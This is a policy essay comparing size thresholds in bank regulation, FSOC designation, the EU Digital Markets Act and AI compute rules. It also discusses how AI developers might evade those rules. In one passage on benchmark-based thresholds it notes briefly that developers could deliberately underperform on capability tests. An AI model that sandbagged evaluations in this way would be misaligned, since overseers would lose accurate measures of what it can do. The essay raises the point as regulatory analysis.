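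The two trade groups asked the Fed in June to adjust the 2019 tiers as well and to index them automatically, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). In September Reuters reported that the Fed was preparing to raise them (PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares to Lift Thresholds That Trigger Stricter Bank Oversight* (2026)). The $700 billion threshold would rise to nearly $1 trillion, and some of the duties that begin at $100 billion would begin at about $150 billion, according to a Chinese account of the same report, 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). GDP growth of 42 percent would raise the $100 billion threshold to only $142 billion, so the Fed may be rounding up or counting from an earlier year.

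Only Congress can change some thresholds, such as the $100 billion threshold for the Fed's stress tests. A House committee has passed a bill to index the tiers, according to *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026). *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reports a similar effort in the Senate.

On December 1 Bowman told Congress that the Fed was still developing a proposal to update the dollar thresholds in the rules it writes alone and add a five-year indexing mechanism. EconoTimes reports that some of these thresholds are four decades old. The proposal may not cover all the duties attached to the 2019 tiers, because some come from rules the Fed wrote jointly with other regulators.

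### The case against automatic increases

Banks that commented on the FDIC's rule said their assets had grown because of inflation, changes in the industry and a surge in deposits during the pandemic, not because they had become riskier. But this kind of growth can create risk, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Thresholds indexed to total banking assets would have risen during the deposit surge, when some banks most needed supervisors' attention.

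A larger bank can also be harder to rescue, even if it has grown only as fast as the economy. When a bank fails, the FDIC usually looks for another bank to take it over, and there are now about a third as many banks as in 1993. Higher thresholds may speed up this decline, since lawyers and analysts expect the Fed's plan to encourage mergers between mid-sized banks. Critics of such mergers expect them to reduce competition and make the financial system riskier.

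Letting a fixed threshold fall relative to the economy may even be useful. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the assets of banks with more than $250 billion fell sharply relative to GDP between 2009 and 2017. They considered this good for financial stability, though they could not show that regulation had caused it. If fixed thresholds helped to restrain these banks, indexing the thresholds to GDP would weaken that restraint.

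Automatic increases also exempt banks from rules without anyone checking how risky the banks are. Suppose a bank with $1.05 billion in assets has moved heavily into property loans. If the audit threshold rises to $1.1 billion in 2027, the bank no longer needs an audit. The FDIC won't ask for public comments before such an increase, which takes effect even if the agency never publishes the new number.

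The same objection applies to a fixed threshold, though, because inflation pushes banks over it without any review of their risk. Until a regulator acts, a fixed threshold makes the law gradually stricter, while an indexed one keeps its scope roughly steady. The choice therefore depends partly on whether lawmakers worry more that regulators will forget to relax a rule or to tighten it.

Predictability is the remaining advantage of a fixed number. A bank can plan for years around a threshold of $10 billion, but an indexed threshold depends on inflation or growth, which nobody can forecast well. Less frequent adjustments make planning easier but let the threshold get further out of date between them. Suppose the economy grows by 5 percent a year in nominal terms and the Fed adjusts a $100 billion threshold every five years. A bank that starts with $95 billion and grows at the same rate crosses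 the threshold in the second year. It drops below again in the fifth, when the threshold rises to about $128 billion, so it would have built a compliance department for about three years of duties.

The FDIC also considered setting several higher levels for a threshold in advance, and moving to the next level only when inflation would have raised the threshold that far. Banks would then know each new level, but not when it would apply.

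### Population, market share and review

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its threshold in users instead of dollars, so inflation doesn't affect it. The threshold is 45 million, which was about 10 percent of the EU's population in 2020. If the population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, the European Commission must reset the threshold to 10 percent of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. The population was about 447 million in 2020, so it would have to grow to nearly 470 million to raise the threshold, which would then become 47 million. The population has grown by less than 1 percent since 2020, so the threshold will probably stay the same for years.

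Unlike the FDIC's formula, the DSA's link to population can lower the threshold as well as raise it. The link doesn't correct for growth in the number of online services each person uses, so more platforms cross the threshold as that number rises. But those platforms do reach a tenth of the public, which is what the threshold is meant to detect.

Some measures need no separate index. Hou and Warusawitharana note that the Basel Committee's score for global banks is one, because it is built from market shares. If every bank in the sample doubles its derivatives, every score stays the same. This corrects for inflation and industry growth, but it also hides any danger that grows at all the banks at once.

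| Method | What it holds steady | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | Size in real terms | Growth of the whole economy |
| Nominal GDP, or national product for US merger notifications | Size relative to the economy | An industry that outgrows the economy |
| Total industry assets | Share of the industry | An industry that becomes too large or risky |
| Population | Share of the public reached | Changes in how people use a service |
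| Market-share score | Importance relative to other large firms | Risk that rises at all of them |
| Periodic review | Whatever the regulator chooses | Any drift, if the review does not happen |

Of these methods, only a review can take into account that firms of a given size have become more or less dangerous. It is also the only practical choice when no published index tracks the quantity the threshold measures, as with training compute.

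But regulators often fail to carry out the reviews they promise. US regulators declined to index the 2019 tiers and said they would review them periodically instead. The Fed had made a similar promise in 2015 about the factors in its surcharge for global banks. According to the Bank Policy Institute, neither review had taken place by September 2025. A law can guard against this by setting a date for the review, or by indexing the threshold in the meantime.

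## When may a regulator depart from the number?

A regulator might never carry out a promised review of a threshold or use its power to designate individual firms. Two laws that combine numerical thresholds with judgment have had very different results. In the US, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) once used a number to choose which large firms to examine, but it then had to show that each one could endanger the financial system. In the EU, to avoid designation, a firm that crosses the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has to show that it is not an important gateway to consumers. FSOC has designated four firms since 2010, and none of them is still designated. The European Commission designated six in its first round of decisions.

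### The $50 billion screen

In 2008 the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue AIG, an insurance group that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. Two years later the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the main financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial firm for Federal Reserve supervision and prudential standards if serious financial trouble at the firm, or the nature of its business, could threaten US financial stability (FSOC, 2026).

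The Act gave no asset threshold for these firms, so the council wrote one into its own guidance in 2012. A firm passed the first stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other tests:

- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the firm defaults
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in debt
- assets of at least 15 times its equity
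- short-term debt of at least 10 percent of its assets

The council expected fewer than 50 firms to pass the first stage, and passing imposed no duties on them. In the second stage, staff studied each firm using public information and other regulators' data. In the third, they asked the firm for confidential information. The council then voted on a proposed designation, offered the firm a hearing and voted again.

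The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurers Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014.

### How GE Capital and MetLife got out

GE Capital cut its assets from $549 billion at the end of 2012 to $265 billion in early 2016, reduced its short-term borrowing and gave up its US banks. The council released it from designation in June 2016. GE Capital was still more than five times the first-stage threshold of $50 billion, so an automatic trigger at that size would have kept it under the stricter rules. Because the council considered danger as well as size, GE Capital had a reason to become safer in ways other than shrinking. Escaping designation was not its only motive, because General Electric's investors also wanted a smaller finance business.

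MetLife sued, and a federal district court struck down its designation in March 2016. The council's guidance had said that it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress. For MetLife, the council instead assumed distress and asked what would follow. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had changed its approach without explanation. She also faulted it for not estimating the losses that MetLife's trading partners would suffer, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

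The council could have avoided the first problem by following its guidance or explaining the change. Weighing likelihood against cost is much harder. Suppose a firm's collapse would do $500 billion of damage, and designation would cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of collapse. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year without designation, designation prevents $250 million of expected damage a year and is worth the cost. If it is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is only $25 million a year. Such firms fail too rarely for anyone to tell these two probabilities apart, and AIG still had a high credit rating shortly before its rescue. A council that must establish the likelihood of distress will therefore struggle to justify designating almost any firm.

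The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. The council had released AIG a few months earlier, and it released Prudential in October 2018.

### Guidance that changes with the president

The council has rewritten its guidance each time the White House has changed parties. The Federal Register (2023) traces the earlier versions, and a law firm's analysis (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) describes the newest.

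| Guidance | Where a review starts | Must the council assess the likelihood of distress? | Must it weigh costs and benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (Obama) | Firms that pass the $50 billion screen | Yes, according to the MetLife ruling | No |
| 2019 (Trump) | Risky activities across a market; no numerical screen | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 (Biden) | Activities or firms, with no order of priority | No | No |
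| Proposed 2026 (Trump) | Risky activities across a market | Yes | Yes |

A reasonable argument for starting with activities is that if 20 funds all make the same risky trade, designating the largest one may only move the trade to the other 19. But the council cannot regulate an activity itself. It can only recommend that other regulators do so, and they may decline.

The 2026 proposal would also make the council consider whether regulation impedes economic growth. A new "off-ramp", described by KPMG (2026), would let the council identify steps a firm could take to address the risks. A firm could then reduce its risks as GE Capital did, but without first spending years under supervision. It has little reason to do so, however, if it doubts that it would otherwise be designated.

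That doubt is well founded, since the council has designated no firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Timing helps explain why even a willing administration achieved little, because a firm under review can often wait for the next election. The council designated MetLife 17 months after telling it that it had reached the third stage. A review of the same length that began when the Biden administration issued its guidance in November 2023 would have ended in April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office.

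The council would probably have designated very few firms in these years whether or not any posed a threat. The lack of designations is therefore weak evidence of how safe the firms are, and it does not prove that the council has missed a dangerous one.

### Three numbers and a presumption

The DMA, an EU law adopted in 2022, regulates large digital platforms that stand between businesses and consumers. It calls them gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not favor its own products and must let customers move their data, among other duties. The law describes a gatekeeper in words and then gives a number for each part of the description:

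| A gatekeeper has | The law presumes this if the firm has |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three EU countries |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU |
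| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A firm that meets all of these thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The firm can argue that its service is an exception, but the Commission can reject its arguments at once unless they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they do, the Commission can open an investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

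The DMA also forbids firms from splitting a service to stay below the thresholds. Apple argued that its Safari browser was three browsers, one each for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to meet them. The Commission treated all three as one browser.

### Who has managed to rebut it?

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged its designation and lost in the General Court in July 2024. Its market value exceeded the €75 billion threshold, but its turnover did not exceed the turnover threshold. ByteDance argued that its value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta. The court replied that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed that it had the means to profit from those users. It added that TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018 but had established itself by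 2023, having grown to half the size of Facebook within a few years.

ByteDance had to do more than raise a doubt. The court required evidence that made it highly plausible that the presumption was wrong.

Apple and Microsoft were more successful in avoiding designation. In February 2024, after five-month investigations, the Commission decided not to designate Apple's messaging service iMessage, or Microsoft's search engine Bing, browser Edge and advertising service. Microsoft had argued that Bing and Edge were far smaller than their Google rivals. Because Bing comes with Windows, it can reach 45 million people even if it is not how most businesses find customers. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the Commission also decided not to designate Apple Maps and Apple Ads in February 2026, because relatively few Europeans use Apple Maps and Apple Ads has a small share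 of its market. That decision came less than three months after Apple's notification.

Rebuttals have been fairly common. By February 2026, the Commission had designated 23 services that met the numbers and excused at least 12, including Gmail and X. By the Commission's own judgment, the numbers alone would have been wrong about a third of the time. Apple and Microsoft had services excused but remained gatekeepers for others, so the Commission gave up less than if it had released either firm altogether.

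### Designation below the numbers

The DMA also lets the Commission designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds after an investigation, a power comparable to calling in a small merger. In April 2024 the Commission used this power for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had 11 times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The Commission found that both groups were locked in and expected the number of end users to rise. This modest departure from the threshold took about eight months.

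The Commission took a bolder step with cloud computing on November 18, 2025, when it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, which rent out computing power and storage. It also began a third, on whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services at all (European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025)). AWS and Azure are the largest cloud services in the EU, but they don't meet the numerical thresholds, probably because most of their customers are businesses. Someone who watches a film stored on Amazon's servers is a customer of the film service, not of AWS. Counting end users works for a social network, but it misses people who rely on a cloud service through other firms.

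In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate both Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) cites their large turnover and investment, the high cost of switching to a rival, and their hold on new demand for AI computing. AWS replied that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that further rules could deter investment (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*).

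Investigations of this kind should take about a year, but this one has taken longer. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, December 6, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the Commission would designate both services, though the Commission had not announced a decision. If it does designate them, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply.

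### What a presumption does to the burden of proof

Suppose a regulator examines ten large services. The evidence clearly shows that four are gatekeepers and two are not, but it is inconclusive for the other four. The regulator can designate four services if it must prove its case, and eight if the firms must prove theirs. The presumption decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't improve the evidence.

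Who bore the burden of proof largely explains why MetLife won and ByteDance lost. The council bore it in MetLife's case, so it counted against the council that nobody could show how likely MetLife was to fail. ByteDance had to prove its own case, and nobody could show conclusively that TikTok was too weak to be a gatekeeper. Placing the burden on the firm made sense for Zalando's user count. It is harder to defend for predictions of how the whole financial system would behave in a crisis, because an insurer knows no more about that than its regulator.

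| | US council | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| From adoption of the law to first designations | About 3 years | About 1 year |
| First round | 2 firms | 6 firms, 22 services |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The council | The firm above the numbers, the Commission below them |
| Main way of correcting errors | A yearly review of each designation | Rebuttal above the numbers, investigation below them |
| Best-known lawsuit | MetLife won | ByteDance lost |

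The two regimes differ in more than the burden of proof. American courts may be less deferential, and the council needs a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the council's weakness comes from the lack of a presumption.

### Automatic triggers or discretion?

The best argument for an automatic trigger is that it applies even when officials are reluctant to act. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council had fewer than 50 firms to examine but designated only four, and lawsuits and elections limited it more than its workload did. Its $50 billion screen could not stop either from limiting designations because it was only guidance, and the council dropped it in 2019. This experience weakens the argument, made in court by Amazon and the Wikimedia Foundation, that regulators don't need a fixed number when only a few firms are involved.

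Lawmakers set an automatic trigger once, so firms have fewer chances to lobby against it, though they do lobby over the number. For the DMA, the Commission proposed a turnover threshold of €6.5 billion, the European Parliament wanted €8 billion, and the final figure was €7.5 billion. Once the law passed, a firm above the thresholds could no longer avoid designation by persuading a minister that the law was a bad idea.

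The argument over the council's guidance reopens every few years. Trade groups wrote to the Treasury about the guidance in July 2025, eight months before the new proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and a Joint Trades Coalition (2026) filed comments on the last day allowed. The letter and comments don't show that these groups shaped the proposal, which mostly restores what the first Trump administration had adopted.

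The case for discretion is that any threshold rests on a guess about which quantity matters, and the guess gets worse as an industry changes. The Digital Markets Act's thresholds covered Bing but not the cloud services that much of Europe's economy relies on. Raising or lowering the threshold of 45 million users could not have corrected both errors.

Discretion also allows regulators to consider factors that the law doesn't list. When the Commission announced its preliminary view on cloud services, Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice presidents, spoke of securing Europe's "tech sovereignty", which is not one of the DMA's criteria for a gatekeeper. The choice of targets can also be disputed. *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, warns that leaving out Google's smaller cloud business could give it an unfair advantage.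 An automatic trigger would have avoided that dispute, because the threshold would have determined whether Google was included.

A regulator may also leave its discretion unused. A British inquiry recommended that the UK's competition authority consider designating AWS and Microsoft under a similar law. According to PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft*, the authority had taken no further steps by the time the EU opened its own investigations.

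## What carries over to thresholds for AI?

Lawmakers writing AI rules also have to choose between automatic triggers and discretion. The EU put both into its AI Act, while California and New York rely on fixed numbers. Experience with regulating banks, platforms and factories is a good guide to only some parts of these laws.

### The triggers in force

The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, a design from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

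A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential, using criteria such as the number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act.

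California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two thresholds. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

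New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version with thresholds based partly on training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same two numerical thresholds.

Other American thresholds did not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, recounts that President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A threshold in an executive order is about as durable as the US stability council's guidance, which changes with each president.

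The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, needs no threshold because it is a set of voluntary commitments by named companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A named company can't avoid coverage by training a slightly smaller model, but a company can decline to sign, and a new developer isn't covered until somebody adds it.

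### What does it cost to stay below the line?

A developer that stays below a compute threshold ends up with a weaker model than it had planned. Scaling laws describe how much weaker. They relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In an illustrative version, where C is training compute,

loss is proportional to C^(−0.05)

so a developer that divides its compute by k multiplies its loss by k^0.05.

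The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. A developer that stops at the threshold can therefore wait until better algorithms let it reach the loss it originally wanted without crossing the threshold. The last column shows how long it would have to wait.

| Planned compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Rise in loss from stopping at the threshold | Wait for better algorithms |
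|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 3.5% | 9 months |
| 10 | 12% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 26% | 5 years |

Like banks, AI developers can avoid a threshold without much sacrifice only if they are close to it. A developer planning to exceed it by 20 percent could trim its training run and lose little. A developer planning to exceed it tenfold would fall years behind its competitors if it cut its run to stay below the threshold, which would be far worse for it than publishing a safety plan.

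Even a small rise in loss could matter if an ability appears suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, because an almost correct answer counts as wrong. Either way, a developer can't be sure what it gives up by stopping just short of a threshold.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that companies generally want to grow, so a threshold based on size works against what they want. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion to avoid a threshold, for example, gives up profit. But compute is a cost that developers already want to cut, so one that finds a way to train with less of it saves money and also escapes the duties.

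This is true of efficiency, but the largest developers have put the savings into bigger runs, and the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Heim and Koessler also point out that using less compute with the same methods produces a less capable model, which is usually less risky. A developer that does this to stay under a threshold has changed what it builds, and regulators may be content with that. A model that needs less compute but is just as capable as those above the threshold is a harder case. Developers look for more efficient methods with or without a threshold, so the problem here is more that the threshold goes out of date than that firms avoid it.

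The duties also give developers little reason to stay small, because most of them involve testing, publishing and reporting. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 A100 chips for a year, and few companies would shrink such a project to avoid reporting on it. The incentive would grow if lawmakers later used the same threshold to impose something expensive, as Congress tried to do when it based a methane charge on a threshold that EPA had chosen for reporting.

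### Which operations count?

A developer can also stay below the threshold by leaving some of its compute out of the count. When the law-journal article appeared, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The AI Act also counts later stages, such as fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) and other material changes to the model.

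A model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ afterwards is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ if only pre-training counts, and 10 percent above it if the later operations count too.

Heim and Koessler preferred the narrow count, which excludes fine-tuning, because scaling laws describe pre-training and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, or 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other companies also keep fine-tuning a model after its release, so including that compute would require repeated measurement. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If so, a model at half the threshold could perform like one at 2.5 to 10 times the threshold.

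The case for the narrow count has weakened since the EU drafted its law. At that time, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, artificial data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. These methods can use a lot of compute that regulators' counts often leave out.

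Splitting is also a problem for AI thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a Canadian AI developer, describes systems in which one model passes its output to the next. If three such models took 4 × 10²⁴ operations each to train, every one would be well below the EU threshold, but their total would exceed it. Adding up their training compute could exaggerate the danger of a modest product, while counting the models separately could miss what the combined system can do. Judges ask much the same question about peat plots and ring roads, and their tests would help here. If one company trained all three models and none is useful without the others, they are in effect a single model.

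Those tests work less well when the parts have different owners. A company can download another developer's model and improve it with a small fraction of the original compute. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the original model's compute. Both rules spare companies that make small changes, but they would also not cover a change that removes a model's safeguards with little compute.

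### Would anyone notice bunching?

Researchers found French firms clustering at 49 employees by comparing thousands of companies. There are far fewer large AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations in April 2025.

With so few models, a cluster is hard to tell from luck. If 20 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about a third of the threshold to three times it, two should fall between 80 and 100 percent of the threshold. A researcher who found four would have twice the expected number, but chance alone would produce four or more about one time in eight.

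The error in measuring compute is also larger than the effect. Outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute from what its developer has published about chips, data and training time. Developers know more, but the Commission's guidelines accept their estimates if these are accurate to within 30 percent. A model reported at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. A developer could choose convenient assumptions within that margin, and nobody could distinguish the result from an honest estimate.

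Heim and Koessler argued that the exact method of counting compute isn't critical, because compute grows about fourfold every year. They are right about most models, which are far from the threshold, but the method still matters for models close to it. Similarly, the number of devices per visitor matters only to a platform with about 45 million users.

A regulator looking for avoidance would do better to compare a developer's plans with the model it trained. It could also ask the companies that rent out computing power, which can confirm how much the developer used without revealing the details of the model.

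### A threshold that ages in months

Prices take 78 years to rise tenfold at 3 percent inflation, while the compute behind leading models, growing four- to fivefold a year, rises tenfold in 17 to 20 months. Regulators update bank thresholds every few decades, but a compute threshold becomes just as outdated before a legislature could finish amending it.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models different thresholds would cover. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training published models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

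| Year | All models above 10²⁵ by year-end | All models above 10²⁶ by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals, while the last counts only one year's releases, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Going by the medians, 32 new models cross the EU's fixed threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028, which is still about three times the roughly 15 a year that cross the relative one.

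When the method was applied to 2020 through 2023, the true numbers always fell within its intervals, but this is a mild test because the method was fitted to those years. The forecasts also don't show how many models a regulator will have to supervise. Some developers won't offer their models in Europe, and a database of notable models probably misses some that are offered there. Companies have to hire the compliance staff, and a dozen of them could easily produce most of the 165 models.

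A threshold that moves with the largest model would keep the regulator's workload steady. But it has the same weakness as the Basel Committee's score for global banks, which doesn't rise when all banks become more dangerous together. Suppose the largest model took 10²⁶ operations to train and the threshold is a tenth of that. Eighteen months later, at recent rates of growth, the largest model takes about 10²⁷ operations and the threshold has risen to 10²⁶. Algorithms have also improved, so a new model can match the original one with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This model would have been above the old threshold but is well below the new one, even though it needs supervision if the original model did.

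Regulators argue about how fast a bank threshold should rise, but they can't agree whether a compute threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Growing evidence that models of a given size are harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so would a growing number of small companies above it. Ball thinks neither raising the threshold with the frontier nor keeping it fixed works. If it rises, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon build equally capable models. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry.

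Ball's dilemma is real, but regulators can soften it by deciding whether a threshold is for detecting new dangers or controlling known ones, since a single threshold can't do both. A threshold for detecting new dangers when they first appear can rise as each generation of models proves safe, while one for controlling a known danger has to stay where it is or fall.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall, somebody must have the power to change it. The Commission has that power. California's law only tells a state agency to recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature. EPA's experience with greenhouse gases shows what can happen when an agency cannot change a number that no longer makes sense. Having the power does not guarantee that the Commission will use it, since US bank regulators promised to review their thresholds and then did not.

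### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though they don't claim that it measures danger well. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

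Cohere disputes both that compute tracks capability and that capability tracks risk. Better data and training methods can make a small model stronger than a large one. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Risk also depends on where people use a model. The same system might search a historical archive or summarize medical notes, and only the second use can harm a patient. Cohere would prefer thresholds that move with the top scores on regularly updated tests.

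Cohere sells models that need relatively little compute, so its argument suits its business, but the facts it cites are sound. Most of them compare newer models with older ones, so they show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, not that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models is the most capable. Thresholds based on test scores would also give developers a new reason to do badly on tests. Cohere's complaint that hardly any existing model met the thresholds was out of date within a year.

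*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that critics overlook the cost of the alternative. Without a filter, a regulator would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. At a hypothetical $1 million for a full set of tests, testing 1,000 models would cost $1 billion, while testing only the 20 largest would cost $20 million. Start-ups would pay much of the extra cost.

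That reply works for dangers that first appear in the largest models. It doesn't work for a small model trained on DNA sequences, which is why the 2023 executive order gave such models a threshold a thousand times lower. It also doesn't work for fake sexual images or biased hiring tools, which Transformer concedes need other rules.

A filter also makes the two kinds of error less serious. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some tests. A strict limit on what the developer may do with the model would be much harder to justify based on compute alone.

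### Revenue as an alternative

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that legislators who want to spare small companies should base thresholds on revenue. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so would gain from a rule that exempts companies with high spending and low sales.

Appenzeller and Perault's best point is that nobody can say exactly what it costs to train a modern model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a model by fine-tuning one of Meta's on reasoning examples generated by another DeepSeek model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the fine-tuning cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind it, at both companies, cost close to $1 billion. A threshold of $100 million in training costs could cover this model or exempt it, depending on how much of the earlier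 research is counted. Revenue is easier to measure because it comes from ordinary accounts and belongs to one company.

Revenue is a sensible measure if the aim is to spare small firms a fixed cost, because it indicates whether a company can afford the duties. But it is a poor indicator of whether the company's model is dangerous. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models before it sells anything. Competition authorities faced this problem when Facebook bought WhatsApp.

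The level of the threshold also matters. Appenzeller and Perault mention figures ranging from $5 million to $550 billion in earlier bills. A revenue threshold of $5 million would cover many start-ups, while one of $550 billion would exempt both OpenAI and Anthropic.

California's combination of a compute threshold and a revenue threshold is better than either alone. Compute determines which models are covered, and revenue determines how much their developers must do. A start-up with no sales still has to report incidents if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't have to publish a full safety plan. Its duties may therefore be too light if its model is the most dangerous one built that year.

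### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, or token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws predict. Better algorithms lower this loss even if compute stays the same, so a threshold based on perplexity would not become outdated as algorithms improve, and it would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

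Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), no company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.70 to 0.68. That range is only 3 percent wide, and under the illustrative scaling law a developer could cross it with 1.8 times as much compute. This suggests that even the small losses in the avoidance table may matter a lot.

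Loss per token depends partly on how a company divides text into tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,690, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The second model then seems to be far beyond the limit. Measuring loss per character would easily fix this, as long as everyone used the same test passages.

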